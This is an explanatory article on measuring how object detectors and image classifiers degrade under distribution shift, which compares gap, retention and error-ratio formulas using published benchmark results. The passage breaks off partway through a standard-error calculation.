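# The robustness gap: measuring how perception models degrade under distribution shift

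## What is a robustness gap, and why is it measured?

A robustness gap is the drop in a model's performance when its test data do not resemble its training data. Researchers measure it mostly for perception systems, the software that turns the output of cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as a car ahead or a pedestrian at the kerb. Developers train these systems on a finite set of images, so a system in use will eventually meet conditions that the set lacked. Researchers measure the gap to quantify how much worse the system performs in such conditions.

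In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors only on clear daytime street scenes, then tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. One of the five, YOLO11m, a mid-sized model from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of fast detectors, scored 0.6818 on clear scenes and 0.5157 in snow, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference between the two scores, 0.1661, is the model's robustness gap in snow.

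### Clean data, shifted data and the difference between them

The training distribution is the population of possible images from which a model's training images are drawn, including how often each kind of place, weather, camera and object appears. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the population of images that the model later receives. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) sorts these shifts by what changes. Covariate shift alters how the inputs look, label shift alters how often each kind of object appears, and concept shift alters which label goes with which image. Real data often combine these types. Bad weather changes how images look, but the mix of objects can change with it. People make up 9% of the labelled objects in the clear test images of Mahin and colleagues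 and 23% of those in their snow images.

To measure the effect of a shift, an evaluator needs two test sets, both kept out of training. The clean test set resembles the training data and the shifted test set departs from it. If P stands for whatever performance measure the evaluator has chosen, then

robustness gap = P(clean) − P(shifted)

in the units of that measure. A positive gap is a loss. Negative gaps do occur: YOLO11m scored 0.6878 in fog, slightly above its clear-weather result, which gives a gap of −0.6 points. It seems unlikely that fog helps a camera. The clear scenes came from one dataset (BDD100K) and the fog scenes from another (ACDC), and the fog scenes may simply have been easier in other respects.

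The term "clean" is also slightly misleading, because it describes conditions that match the training data, not picture quality. For a detector trained on snowy roads, snow would be the clean condition and a dry summer street the shifted one.

### What the scores count

An image classification model picks one label for a whole picture. Accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test images that the model labels correctly. The error rate is the remainder, so 76% accuracy means 24% error. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the robustness gap is 20 percentage points.

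Detection is harder to score because the model has to find each object, draw a box around it and name it. To decide whether a box is correct, evaluators divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover together, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU), and compare the result with a threshold. If the two boxes are the same size but the predicted one is a third of a box-width too far to the right, they share two thirds of a box and together cover four thirds, so the IoU is 0.5, the most common threshold. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) defines a box above the threshold as a true positive, a box below it as a false positive, and a real object that the model fails to detect as a false negative. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds.

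Precision and recall both depend on how low a confidence the user accepts, since a detector attaches a confidence value to every box. A lower cut-off finds more objects but also lets in more false alarms. Average precision avoids the need to choose a single cut-off. Evaluators plot precision against recall across all cut-offs for one class of object and take the area under the curve. The mean of these areas over all classes is mean average precision, or mAP. Mahin and colleagues report mAP50, which counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The COCO detection benchmark uses a stricter version, which *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) describes as an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Because the two versions use different thresholds, subtracting one from the other would give a meaningless result.

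The averaging over classes matters more than one might expect. YOLO11m's result in snow breaks down as follows.

| Class | Clear mAP50 | Snow mAP50 | Gap | Objects in the snow images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8314 | 0.8352 | −0.0038 | 2,371 |
| Bus | 0.6227 | 0.2600 | 0.3627 | 68 |
| Truck | 0.6343 | 0.3924 | 0.2419 | 173 |
| Person | 0.6386 | 0.5751 | 0.0635 | 778 |
| Mean of classes | 0.6818 | 0.5157 | 0.1661 | |

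The detector's score did not drop on cars, by far the most common object. But mAP gives every class the same weight, so 68 buses count as much as 2,371 cars, and buses alone account for more than half of the 16.6-point drop. Recall on buses in snow was 0.34, so the detector found about 23 of the 68. Missing the other 45 is a serious failing in a driving system. However, 68 buses is a small sample, and detecting a few more or fewer would noticeably change the overall drop.

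### Corruptions, natural shifts and attacks

An evaluator can get shifted images by altering old ones or collecting new ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if somebody modified existing images to test robustness, for instance by adding noise, blur or computer-rendered fog. They call it natural if the dataset contains only unmodified images. Mahin and colleagues used camera images of real snow, so theirs is a natural shift. Natural shifts need not be dramatic. For example, Taori and colleagues include ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the test set of ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification.

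An evaluator who uses a synthetic corruption knows exactly what changed and can apply the change to any image at any strength. Natural shifts are useful because they consist of the kind of images a deployed system will receive, although nobody can list everything that changed.

Adversarial perturbations are a different matter. Here somebody computes a small change to an image for the purpose of making a model fail. Taori and colleagues file these under synthetic shifts, which is fair enough as a description of where the images come from, but there is a good reason to keep them apart. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, state it in two formulas. For a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y, they define

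corruption robustness = the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

adversarial robustness = the minimum, over all changes δ smaller than a budget b, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y

The first quantity is an average over image changes that do not depend on the model being tested. The second is a worst case, which differs from model to model.

An adversarial gap, unlike a gap measured under fog, depends partly on how hard an attacker searches. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) ran two attacks on ConvNeXt-L, a large image classifier that got every clean image right on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step meant to increase the model's error, reduced accuracy to 89.4%. Projected gradient descent, which takes many such steps under the same limit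 on the total change, reduced it to 8.4%. The same model therefore had a gap of 10.6 points under the first attack and 91.6 points under the second.

Researchers do not all agree that an image corruption is a distribution shift. Wang and colleagues treat corrupted images as a case of covariate shift. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, prefer to regard them as rare draws from an unchanged distribution. On their account, taking a street-sign classifier to a country with different signs is a true shift, whereas a freak snowfall at home is an unlikely event that was always possible. The robustness gap is the same under either view, but under the second, the likelihood of the condition also matters. This seems to me the more useful framing for anyone deploying a system, because a loss of 16.6 points in snow should matter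 much less in Egypt than in Norway.

### How ImageNet-C builds a corruption test

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied the dataset that later corruption research has largely taken as its pattern. ImageNet-C starts from the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. A program applies 15 types of corruption to these photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
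- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital effects: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, from mild to strong, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph and 3.75 million test images in all. The program varies the effect between images where possible, so that no two photographs receive the same cloud of fog. The model being tested should have been trained only on ordinary images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do to disclose it. They provide four more corruption types for experimentation.

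This design is strong because the corrupted and clean images show the same scenes. The object, framing and correct label stay fixed, so a fall in accuracy must come from the alteration. Wang and colleagues say this one-to-one match distinguishes corruption tests from most other tests of generalisation. Mahin and colleagues had no such match. Their snow scenes show different streets and traffic from their clear scenes, so their 16.6-point gap combines the effect of snow with every other difference between the two datasets.

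Hendrycks and Dietterich made a strong claim for the benchmark. Their abstract presents it as "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". I doubt that the design can carry this much. Their own definition of corruption robustness is an average over corruptions, with probabilities meant to approximate how often each occurs in the real world, but the benchmark gives all 15 types equal weight. Drenkow and colleagues object on just this point, noting that natural conditions differ widely both in how often they occur and in what they cost. Pixelation and snow are not equally common on a road, nor equally dangerous. (The benchmark's summary score, mean corruption error or mCE, also divides a model's errors by those of an older network, which raises separate problems.)

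### Why not simply report the shifted score?

A model's score on snowy images measures how well it performs in snow, but a low score can have two causes. The model may be fragile, so that snow spoils predictions it would otherwise get right, or it may be weak in general and would have got many of those images wrong in sunshine too. Also reporting the robustness gap, which is the clean score minus the shifted score, is meant to distinguish the two.

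Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary classifiers. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points compared with 5 for the first, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

Whether the first classifier's smaller gap makes it preferable depends on the goal. For someone who must choose one now for use in shifted conditions, the second is better by a point. An engineer with a year to improve them can use the gaps to decide what to work on. The second could regain up to 14 points by becoming less sensitive to the shift, while the first mostly needs to become a better classifier. People also tend to read a large gap as a warning about untested conditions, which requires evidence that models that degrade in one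 condition also degrade in others.

The separation is also imperfect, because a model with low accuracy has little accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 categories scores 0.1% on both clean and corrupted images, so its gap is zero. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) trained classifiers only on images generated by Stable Diffusion and found small gaps between real ImageNet photographs and several naturally shifted datasets, but accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet photographs was only about 30%. They warn that a classifier can close the gap while its accuracy on each dataset falls. A gap is therefore nearly uninterpretable without the two scores used to calculate it.

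### Many names and no agreed definition

The plain difference between clean and shifted performance has no settled name. Drenkow and colleagues use "robustness gap" for the difference in accuracy between clean and corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term the same way, and uses this gap to show that a network loses less accuracy when it keeps the half of its early pathways that corruption disturbs least.

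Bansal and Grover use the term "accuracy gap" and subtract in the opposite order, shifted accuracy minus clean accuracy, so a loss is negative. *VanillaBench* (2026) studies how much defences against adversarial attack reduce ordinary accuracy. It uses the same term for an unrelated quantity, the clean accuracy of a defended model minus that of an undefended one, which involves no shifted data.

Mahin and colleagues report a "performance drop", which is the loss as a percentage of the clean score. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about scientific images and text, calls the same measure "predictive degradation". For YOLO11m in snow, a drop of 24.36% and a gap of 16.6 points describe the same result, but a reader who saw them separately could easily think they were different results.

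Researchers also use the word "robustness" to mean different things. Drenkow and colleagues found it used across the field to mean raw performance on held-out data, stable performance on altered images, generalisation to new domains and resistance to attack. They searched an engineering literature database for work published between January 2012 and July 2021 and selected 53 studies of robustness to non-adversarial changes in images. They found formal mathematical definitions of robustness "largely absent", with a few exceptions such as the average-case definition of Hendrycks and Dietterich and the measures of Taori and colleagues. Of the 53 studies, 38 dealt with image classification and only four with object detection, the task that matters most in the driving examples.

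With a loose definition, a robustness gap can be measured on corruptions the model has already seen in training. In 18 of the 53 studies, the researchers included corruptions in the training data, and in ten of those the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones. If a model is trained on blurred images and tested on the same kind of blur, the test involves no shift in any useful sense, and a small gap gives little information about how the model would handle a condition it had never seen.

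## How is the gap calculated, and do the formulas agree?

Subtraction is only one way to compare a model's clean and shifted results. Many evaluators divide one by the other instead, and the choice can change which of two models looks more robust. The common formulas all need just one model's own results. With P for a performance measure such as accuracy and E for an error measure such as the error rate, they are:

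- robustness gap = P(clean) − P(shifted)
- relative drop = (P(clean) − P(shifted)) / P(clean)
- retention = P(shifted) / P(clean)
- error ratio = E(shifted) / E(clean)

If a classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points, the relative drop is 25%, and the retention is 75%. The error rate rises from 20% to 40%, so the error ratio is 2.

Relative drop and retention add up to one, so they rank models identically. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of person detectors for drone searches, uses relative drop. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, uses retention but calls it "relative robustness". *RobustFormer* (2024) also calls retention "relative robustness", and it defines "absolute robustness" as one minus the gap, with the gap written as a fraction. The classifier above has an absolute robustness of 0.80.

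### What counts as equally robust?

The remaining differences are more than a matter of taste, because each formula builds in a view of how damage should scale with clean performance. Suppose that classifier A is the one above, and that classifier B scores 90% on clean images. For B to count as exactly as robust as A, it would need a shifted accuracy of:

- 70% by the gap, which treats models as equal if they lose the same number of points;
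- 67.5% by retention, which treats them as equal if they lose the same share of their clean accuracy;
- 80% by the error ratio, which treats them as equal if their mistakes multiply by the same factor.

The error ratio is by far the most demanding standard for a good model. B makes half as many mistakes as A on clean images, so to match A's ratio it can lose only half as many accuracy points under shift.

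Now suppose that B actually scores 75% on the shifted images.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Robustness gap | 20 points | 15 points |
| Retention | 75% | 83.3% |
| Error ratio | 2.0 | 2.5 |

B looks more robust by gap and retention but less robust by error ratio. Any shifted score for B between 70% and 80% would produce this conflict. Between 67.5% and 70%, gap and retention would also disagree with each other. The formulas are certain to agree only when the two models have the same clean score, because then only their shifted scores can differ.

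In this example it would be odd to prefer A for its lower error ratio, since A is less accurate in both conditions. The ratio can still be useful. If every mistake triggers an emergency stop, a fleet running B would make 2.5 times as many stops when the weather worsens, and someone planning for that change would want to know. However, the ratio is very sensitive when the clean error is small. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 99% to 98% has an error ratio of 2, the same as A, although it lost only one percentage point.

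Some tasks leave little choice of formula because their usual measure is an error with no upper limit. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 models that estimate how many people are in a picture. They score each model by its mean absolute error, the average number of people by which its count is off, and define relative degradation as the rise in this error divided by the clean error (the error ratio minus one). The median clean error was 63.23 people on one dataset and 7.94 on another with sparser crowds. Miscounting eight more people per image would therefore add about 13% to the error on the denser dataset and about 100% on the sparser one. Hasan and Peng found that the models rank differently by clean error, corrupted error and relative degradation, and they report all three.

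The choice of error metric also affects the ratio. Some researchers use mean squared error (MSE), and others use its square root (RMSE). If all of a model's errors double, its MSE ratio is 4 and its RMSE ratio is 2, so a reader cannot compare error ratios across papers without checking which metric each paper uses.

### A worked case: detectors on corrupted COCO images

The four formulas also disagree about real models. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 corruption types and five severities of ImageNet-C to three detection datasets. One of these was COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each detector gets 75 corrupted scores, and Michaelis and colleagues condense them in two steps:

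mPC = the average of P(c, s) over all 15 corruption types c and all five severities s

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is a shifted score, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) is retention. On COCO, P is the strict version of average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table below gives their COCO results, with the gap added. A detector's backbone is the part of the network that turns pixels into a description of the image, and its head turns this description into boxes and labels. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and the two ResNeXt-101 networks are backbones, listed from lowest to highest capacity.

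| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Gap | Retention (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
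| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

RetinaNet and Hybrid Task Cascade, the weakest and strongest detectors on clean images, have almost the same gap, at 17.8 and 17.9 points. By retention, Hybrid Task Cascade is much more robust, since it keeps about 65% of its clean score and RetinaNet keeps about 50%. The error ratio slightly favors RetinaNet, because its error grows by a factor of 1.28, compared with 1.36 for Hybrid Task Cascade. This ratio treats 100 minus AP as the error, which is only loosely correct because AP is not a share of correct answers. All three formulas use the same four scores, yet they disagree about which detector is more robust. Hybrid Task Cascade scores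 higher on both clean and shifted images.

### Does corruption cost a fixed number of points?

If damage followed a regular pattern, that could settle which formula to use. Michaelis and colleagues found such a pattern when they changed only the backbone of Faster R-CNN. Each type of corruption except the blurs lowered the score by a roughly fixed number of points, whatever the clean score. The largest backbone scored 5.0 points higher than the smallest on clean images and 5.2 points higher on corrupted ones. The gaps for the four backbones were all between 17.6 and 18.1 points.

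Michaelis and colleagues present this result under the heading "Robustness increases with backbone capacity". Retention did rise, from 50.2% to 56.6%, but the gap hardly changed. Retention equals 1 − (gap / clean score), so if the gap stays fixed, retention rises as the clean score improves. With a gap of 17.9 points, a detector with a clean score of 36.3 retains 51% of it, and one with a clean score of 50.6 retains 65%. Hybrid Task Cascade's high retention is what a fixed gap would produce. It is still an advantage to anyone using the detector, but it does not show that corruption damages the detector less.

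With better heads, by contrast, the gap grew while retention stayed constant. Cascade Mask R-CNN, with the same ResNet-50 backbone as the basic Faster R-CNN, scored 4.9 points more on clean images but only 2.5 more on corrupted ones. The detectors with more elaborate heads all kept about 50% of their clean score. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that a head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost. This explanation is plausible and fits a pair of detectors in the table well. Cascade R-CNN with a ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN with the smaller ResNeXt-101 score nearly the same on clean images (40.4 and 40.1), but Faster R-CNN, which has the better backbone, leads by 2.2 points on corrupted ones.

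So neither "same number of points" nor "same share" holds in general, even within one benchmark. The evidence is also limited to a handful of related detectors. One of them, Hybrid Task Cascade, has a stronger backbone, a better head and more training data, so its result cannot show which of these helped. The detectors are also old. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested newer ones, including YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR, and found that their mAP on COCO still falls steadily as severity rises. This does not show whether newer backbones also have a fixed penalty.

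*Robust Onion* reports a linear relationship between a detector's accuracy and its retention, which should not appear if corruption reduced every model's accuracy by the same proportion. This weakens a common argument for retention. The same paper describes retention as independent of absolute performance, and therefore suitable for comparing models and datasets. Division removes the units, but the result can still depend on the model's accuracy.

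Comparisons across datasets need similar care. Michaelis and colleagues also tested the basic Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and the street scenes of Cityscapes. The gap was 31.9 points on PASCAL VOC, 18.1 on COCO and 24.2 on Cityscapes, while retention was 60.4%, 50.2% and 33.4%. PASCAL VOC shows both the largest gap and the highest retention. Its scores use the lenient overlap threshold of 0.5, which helps to explain a clean score of 80.5, and none of the formulas corrects for how strictly the evaluator counts a box as correct. COCO and Cityscapes are easier to compare because they share a measure and the detector's clean scores are almost the same (36.3 and 36.4). Every formula shows the detector degrading more on Cityscapes, which Michaelis and colleagues describe as containing many small objects.

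### When every formula prefers the worse model

A model that does well on all four measures is not necessarily a good choice. Michaelis and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on "stylized" images, in which an algorithm replaces the texture of each photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting. They did this to make the detector rely less on texture. They trained a third version on ordinary and stylized images together.

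| Training images | Clean AP | mPC | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Stylized | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 65.6% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 58.9% |

The detector trained only on stylized images has the smallest gap, the highest retention and the lowest error ratio, at 1.09 against 1.28 for ordinary training. Yet it scores below the ordinary detector on both clean and corrupted images, and its gap is small mainly because its clean score is lower. The detector trained on both kinds of image is the best choice for corrupted conditions, although it doesn't have the best result on any of the robustness measures.

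*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, shows a milder form of the same problem. Under common corruptions, the model ABMIL retained 0.96 of its clean performance and the model ZACH-ViT retained 0.92. But ABMIL had weaker clean results on most datasets, and ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on both clean and corrupted images.

Michaelis and colleagues guard against this by ranking detectors on mPC, the corrupted score itself, and by requiring anyone who submits a result to report the clean score and rPC beside it. This seems the right division of labour, since the clean score and rPC help to show whether a higher mPC came from better detection in general or from less sensitivity to corruption. (A further measure, which Wang and colleagues list as relative corruption error, divides a model's rise in error by that of another network.)

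### Equal weights are still weights

The shifted score used so far, mPC, is an average of 75 scores, and how an evaluator averages them can matter as much as the formula applied afterwards. A plain average weights the 15 corruption types equally, but three of them are forms of noise, so noise makes up a fifth of the score. If detectors that cope with one form of noise also cope with the others, the average in effect counts one ability three times.

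Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, made this idea measurable by defining two corruptions as overlapping if networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. They point out that there is no objective criterion for deciding whether a benchmark represents a wide range of independent corruptions, and propose using the overlaps to build better benchmarks. That would deal with double counting, but not with the fact that some conditions are more common or more dangerous than others.

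Averaging over severities also assumes that the numbered levels are comparable. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) checked this for ImageNet-C-style corruptions, using three standard measures of how far an altered image departs from the original. The levels were unevenly spaced, even within one type of corruption, and for some types the measured distortion did not rise consistently from level to level. Weighting the five levels equally therefore gives more weight to whichever part of the distortion range contains more levels.

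Matching the severity levels by measured distortion would not make them equally hard either. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used physical models to set the severity of simulated smoke and dust. At the highest level, a sample of images from one of their datasets had nearly the same contrast under both (0.0475 and 0.0489). At that level on their other dataset, a YOLOv11 detector found 39.1% of people in the smoke but only 5.8% in the dust. Michaelis and colleagues even found a weak tendency for detectors to retain more of their performance under corruptions that changed pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog, for example, alters the whole image but leaves its local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but does great harm.

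Averaging across models raises a similar but smaller issue. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), which tests models that answer questions about images, calculates the relative drop for a corruption by dividing the sum of all the models' accuracy losses by the sum of their clean accuracies. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 60% and another from 20% to 10%. Together they lose 30 points out of 100, so the pooled relative drop is 30%. Averaging their separate relative drops, 25% and 50%, gives 37.5%. The pooled figure gives more weight to models with higher clean accuracy, while the average of ratios weights all models equally.

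### The area under a severity curve

An evaluator can also plot performance against severity, starting from the clean score at severity 0, and take the area under the curve instead of averaging the corrupted scores. Dividing this area by the width of the severity range gives a normalised area, which is an average that includes the clean score. If straight lines connect the scores at levels 0 to 5, the clean score and the level 5 score each count half as much as each score between them. The normalised area then exceeds the plain mean over levels 1 to 5 by a tenth of the drop from severity 0 to severity 5. For example, if the clean score is 40 and the scores at the five levels are 35, 30, 25, 20 and 15, the plain mean is 25 and the normalised area is 27.5.

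The two figures differ for a trivial reason, so they should not be compared directly. Both also hide how performance changes with severity. A second detector that scores 40 on clean data and 40, 40, 30, 10 and 5 as corruption becomes more severe also has a plain mean of 25. It is unharmed by mild corruption but almost useless under severe corruption, while the detector in the previous paragraph declines evenly. Which detector is preferable depends on whether severe corruption will occur in use.

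If accuracy always fell almost linearly with severity, the mean over five severities would be close to the score at severity 3, and the choice between them would hardly matter. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) relies on the observation that accuracy does fall this way within the tested range. But the shape of a curve depends partly on how the benchmark's designers spaced the severity levels, so a straight line may reflect that spacing as much as the model's behavior.

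### Mean or worst case

An average over corruption types can also hide a complete failure. On one of their two datasets, Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall under rain. When they cut the light to about 4.5% of its original level, none of the three detected anyone. A detector that lost 11% in the rain and 100% in the dark would have an average relative drop of about 55%, which is far from its drop in either condition.

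Reporting the worst result avoids this. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, reports the largest accuracy drop over all its settings. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, combine the two approaches for models that forecast sensor readings. For each of eight faults, such as noise, drift or missing data, they draw the severity at random from the whole range and divide the resulting MSE by the clean MSE. The model's score is the largest of the eight ratios. They average over severity to distinguish a model that deteriorates early from one that deteriorates late, even if both end up equally bad. They take the maximum over faults so that good results on seven cannot hide a severe failure on the eighth.

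The maximum also has drawbacks. The worst fault may differ between models, so, as Windmann and colleagues warn, the scores do not compare models under a common condition. A model with one weakness can also receive the same score as a model with eight. The maximum depends on which conditions the benchmark includes, so adding one harsh corruption can change every score. Reporting the result for each condition seems better than either summary if there is room.

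### Setting negative gaps to zero

Sometimes a model does better on the shifted data. YOLO11m's gap in fog was −0.6 points, and Michaelis and colleagues report a retention of 101.1% for one detector on real rainy scenes. Some might clip such results, recording any negative gap as zero before averaging, on the assumption that corruption cannot really help.

One decent argument for clipping negative gaps to zero is that better performance in rain does not make up for a failure in snow, but a plain average lets one offset the other. However, clipping introduces a bias. Suppose a model is unaffected by four conditions, and chance differences between the test sets produce gaps of −2, −1, 1 and 2 points. The true average gap is zero, and so is the measured one. After clipping, the gaps become 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the model appears to lose 0.75 points. This false loss grows as the test sets get smaller.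 The clipped average also does not equal the clean score minus the mean corrupted score, so readers cannot check one against the other.

Clipping negative gaps also removes a useful warning about the test images. A negative gap often means that the shifted images are easier in some way unrelated to the shift, as probably happened in the fog scenes. The same flaw is likely to affect conditions with a positive gap, where it would go unnoticed. If the concern is that negative gaps hide failures in the average, it is better to report the worst case alongside an unclipped mean.

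### A good average with an early failure

A benchmark from outside computer vision shows how far a model's average and worst-case results can differ. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that use time series from sensors to estimate a quantity that isn't measured directly, such as heart rate from a wrist device. It simulates ten kinds of sensor failure, including constant offset, drift, noise and a stuck reading, and applies each to one sensor channel at a time, at 20 severities from 0.05 to 1.

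They borrow the names mPC and rPC from Michaelis and colleagues, but they measure performance as an error (RMSE). Their rPC is therefore an error ratio, for which 1 means no degradation and higher is worse, whereas the rPC of Michaelis and colleagues measures how much performance is retained, so higher is better.

To these averages Brandt and colleagues add a measure of the worst case, the crossing severity. They compare each model with a naive predictor that ignores the sensors and always answers with the average value from the training data. Then

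crossing severity = the lowest tested severity at which, for at least one kind of failure on at least one channel, RMSE(model) ≥ RMSE(naive predictor)

A single combination of failure and channel is enough to trigger it. Higher values are better, and the best outcome is that the model never crosses. The heart-rate errors for four of the nine models, in beats per minute, were as follows.

| Model | Clean error | Mean error under failures (mPC) | Error ratio (rPC) | Crossing severity |
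|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTSMixer | 9.32 | 10.25 | 1.099 | 0.05 |
| CatBoost | 9.02 | 11.46 | 1.270 | 0.95 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 7.37 | 9.65 | 1.309 | never |
| ModernTCN | 2.41 | 5.27 | 2.187 | 0.45 |

PatchTSMixer has the best error ratio of all nine models, and sensor failures raise its error by an average of 10%. But even at the lowest severity tested, at least one combination of failure and channel makes it no better than the naive predictor, whose error is about 23 beats per minute. This barely changes the average, which covers 1,200 settings (ten failures, six channels and 20 severities). One setting with an error of 23 instead of 9.3 raises the average error by about 0.01 beats per minute. xLSTM-Mixer has a worse error ratio than PatchTSMixer, even though its error is lower both on clean data and on average under failures, and never reaches that of the naive predictor.

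ModernTCN's error more than doubles under failures, which gives it the highest error ratio of the nine models, but its error is by far the lowest both with and without failures. Someone who chose a heart-rate model by error ratio would therefore reject the most accurate one. A high ratio can still reflect a real weakness. In tyre temperature estimation, ModernTCN's error grew almost fivefold, and its average error under failures was the highest of all the models.

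The crossing severity can also be misread. Severity 0.05 is a slight disturbance for most failures, but not for a stuck sensor. At that severity, the simulated fault holds the channel at a constant value close to its average, so the model receives no information from that sensor. Higher severities only change the value at which it sticks. A crossing at low severity may therefore mean that a model depends heavily on one sensor, rather than that it is sensitive to small errors. Because the crossing severity is a minimum, it also depends on a single result out of many. Over the nine datasets, Brandt and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the models in average error and in error ratio, but not in crossing severity (p = 0.187).

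## Which clean result should the shifted result be compared with?

ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier, correctly labels 78.3% of the photographs in the original ImageNet validation set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by closely following the original procedure, and ResNet-152 scores only 67.0% on it. If the same model scored 60% on a set of foggy photographs, its robustness gap in fog would be 18.3 points with the original set as the clean baseline, but 7.0 points with ImageNetV2.

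Both calculations use the same model and the same foggy photographs, and either baseline seems a fair sample of ordinary photographs. Ideally, the clean set would differ from the shifted set only in the condition whose effect the evaluator wants to measure. In practice, the two sets often differ in several other ways, and each difference can enlarge or shrink the gap.

### The same scenes in both conditions

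Synthetic corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C come close to the ideal, because the two sets differ only in the alteration. *VLM-RobustBench*, which tests models that answer questions about pictures, also keeps each question's wording and the answer format fixed, so that only the picture changes.

Clean and shifted sets collected separately can differ in location, object size, labelling rules and class mix. If the fog images come from a motorway and the clear ones from a town, the cars in fog will tend to be farther away and so look smaller. A detector that misses small cars in any weather would then show a gap that fog did not cause. Easier scenes in the shifted set can also hide a real drop in performance.

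*ACDC* (2021) presents a driving dataset with 4,006 images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, in equal parts. The researchers used GPS positions to match each image with one of the same scene in normal conditions. They also labelled 1,503 of the normal-condition images, so an evaluator can score a model on the same places in good and bad conditions. Mahin and colleagues took their clear scenes from BDD100K instead, so their gaps do not come from comparing the same places.

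The two images in each ACDC pair show the same place on different drives. Roads, buildings and trees match, but cars and pedestrians generally don't, and these are the objects a driving system most needs to detect. The camera mounting also varied with the condition. ACDC's normal images are still a much better baseline for its snow images than clear scenes from another city, but they don't isolate the effect of snow as cleanly as a corruption program isolates the effect of added noise.

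### How certain is the gap?

Matching also makes the gap more precise. Suppose that a classifier gets 80% of 500 clean images right and 75% of 500 other, shifted images. The gap is 5 points. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample, is in this case

SE(gap) = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of images. This gives √(0.00032 + 0.000375), or about 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 5.2 points here. The data are therefore compatible with any gap from −0.2 to 10.2 points, including no loss at all.

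Now suppose that the 500 shifted images show the same scenes as the 500 clean ones. Under the shift, the classifier gets 40 scenes (8%) newly wrong and 15 scenes (3%) newly right, while its result on the other 445 does not change. Its accuracy again falls from 80% to 75%. With b for the share newly wrong and c for the share newly right, the standard error becomes

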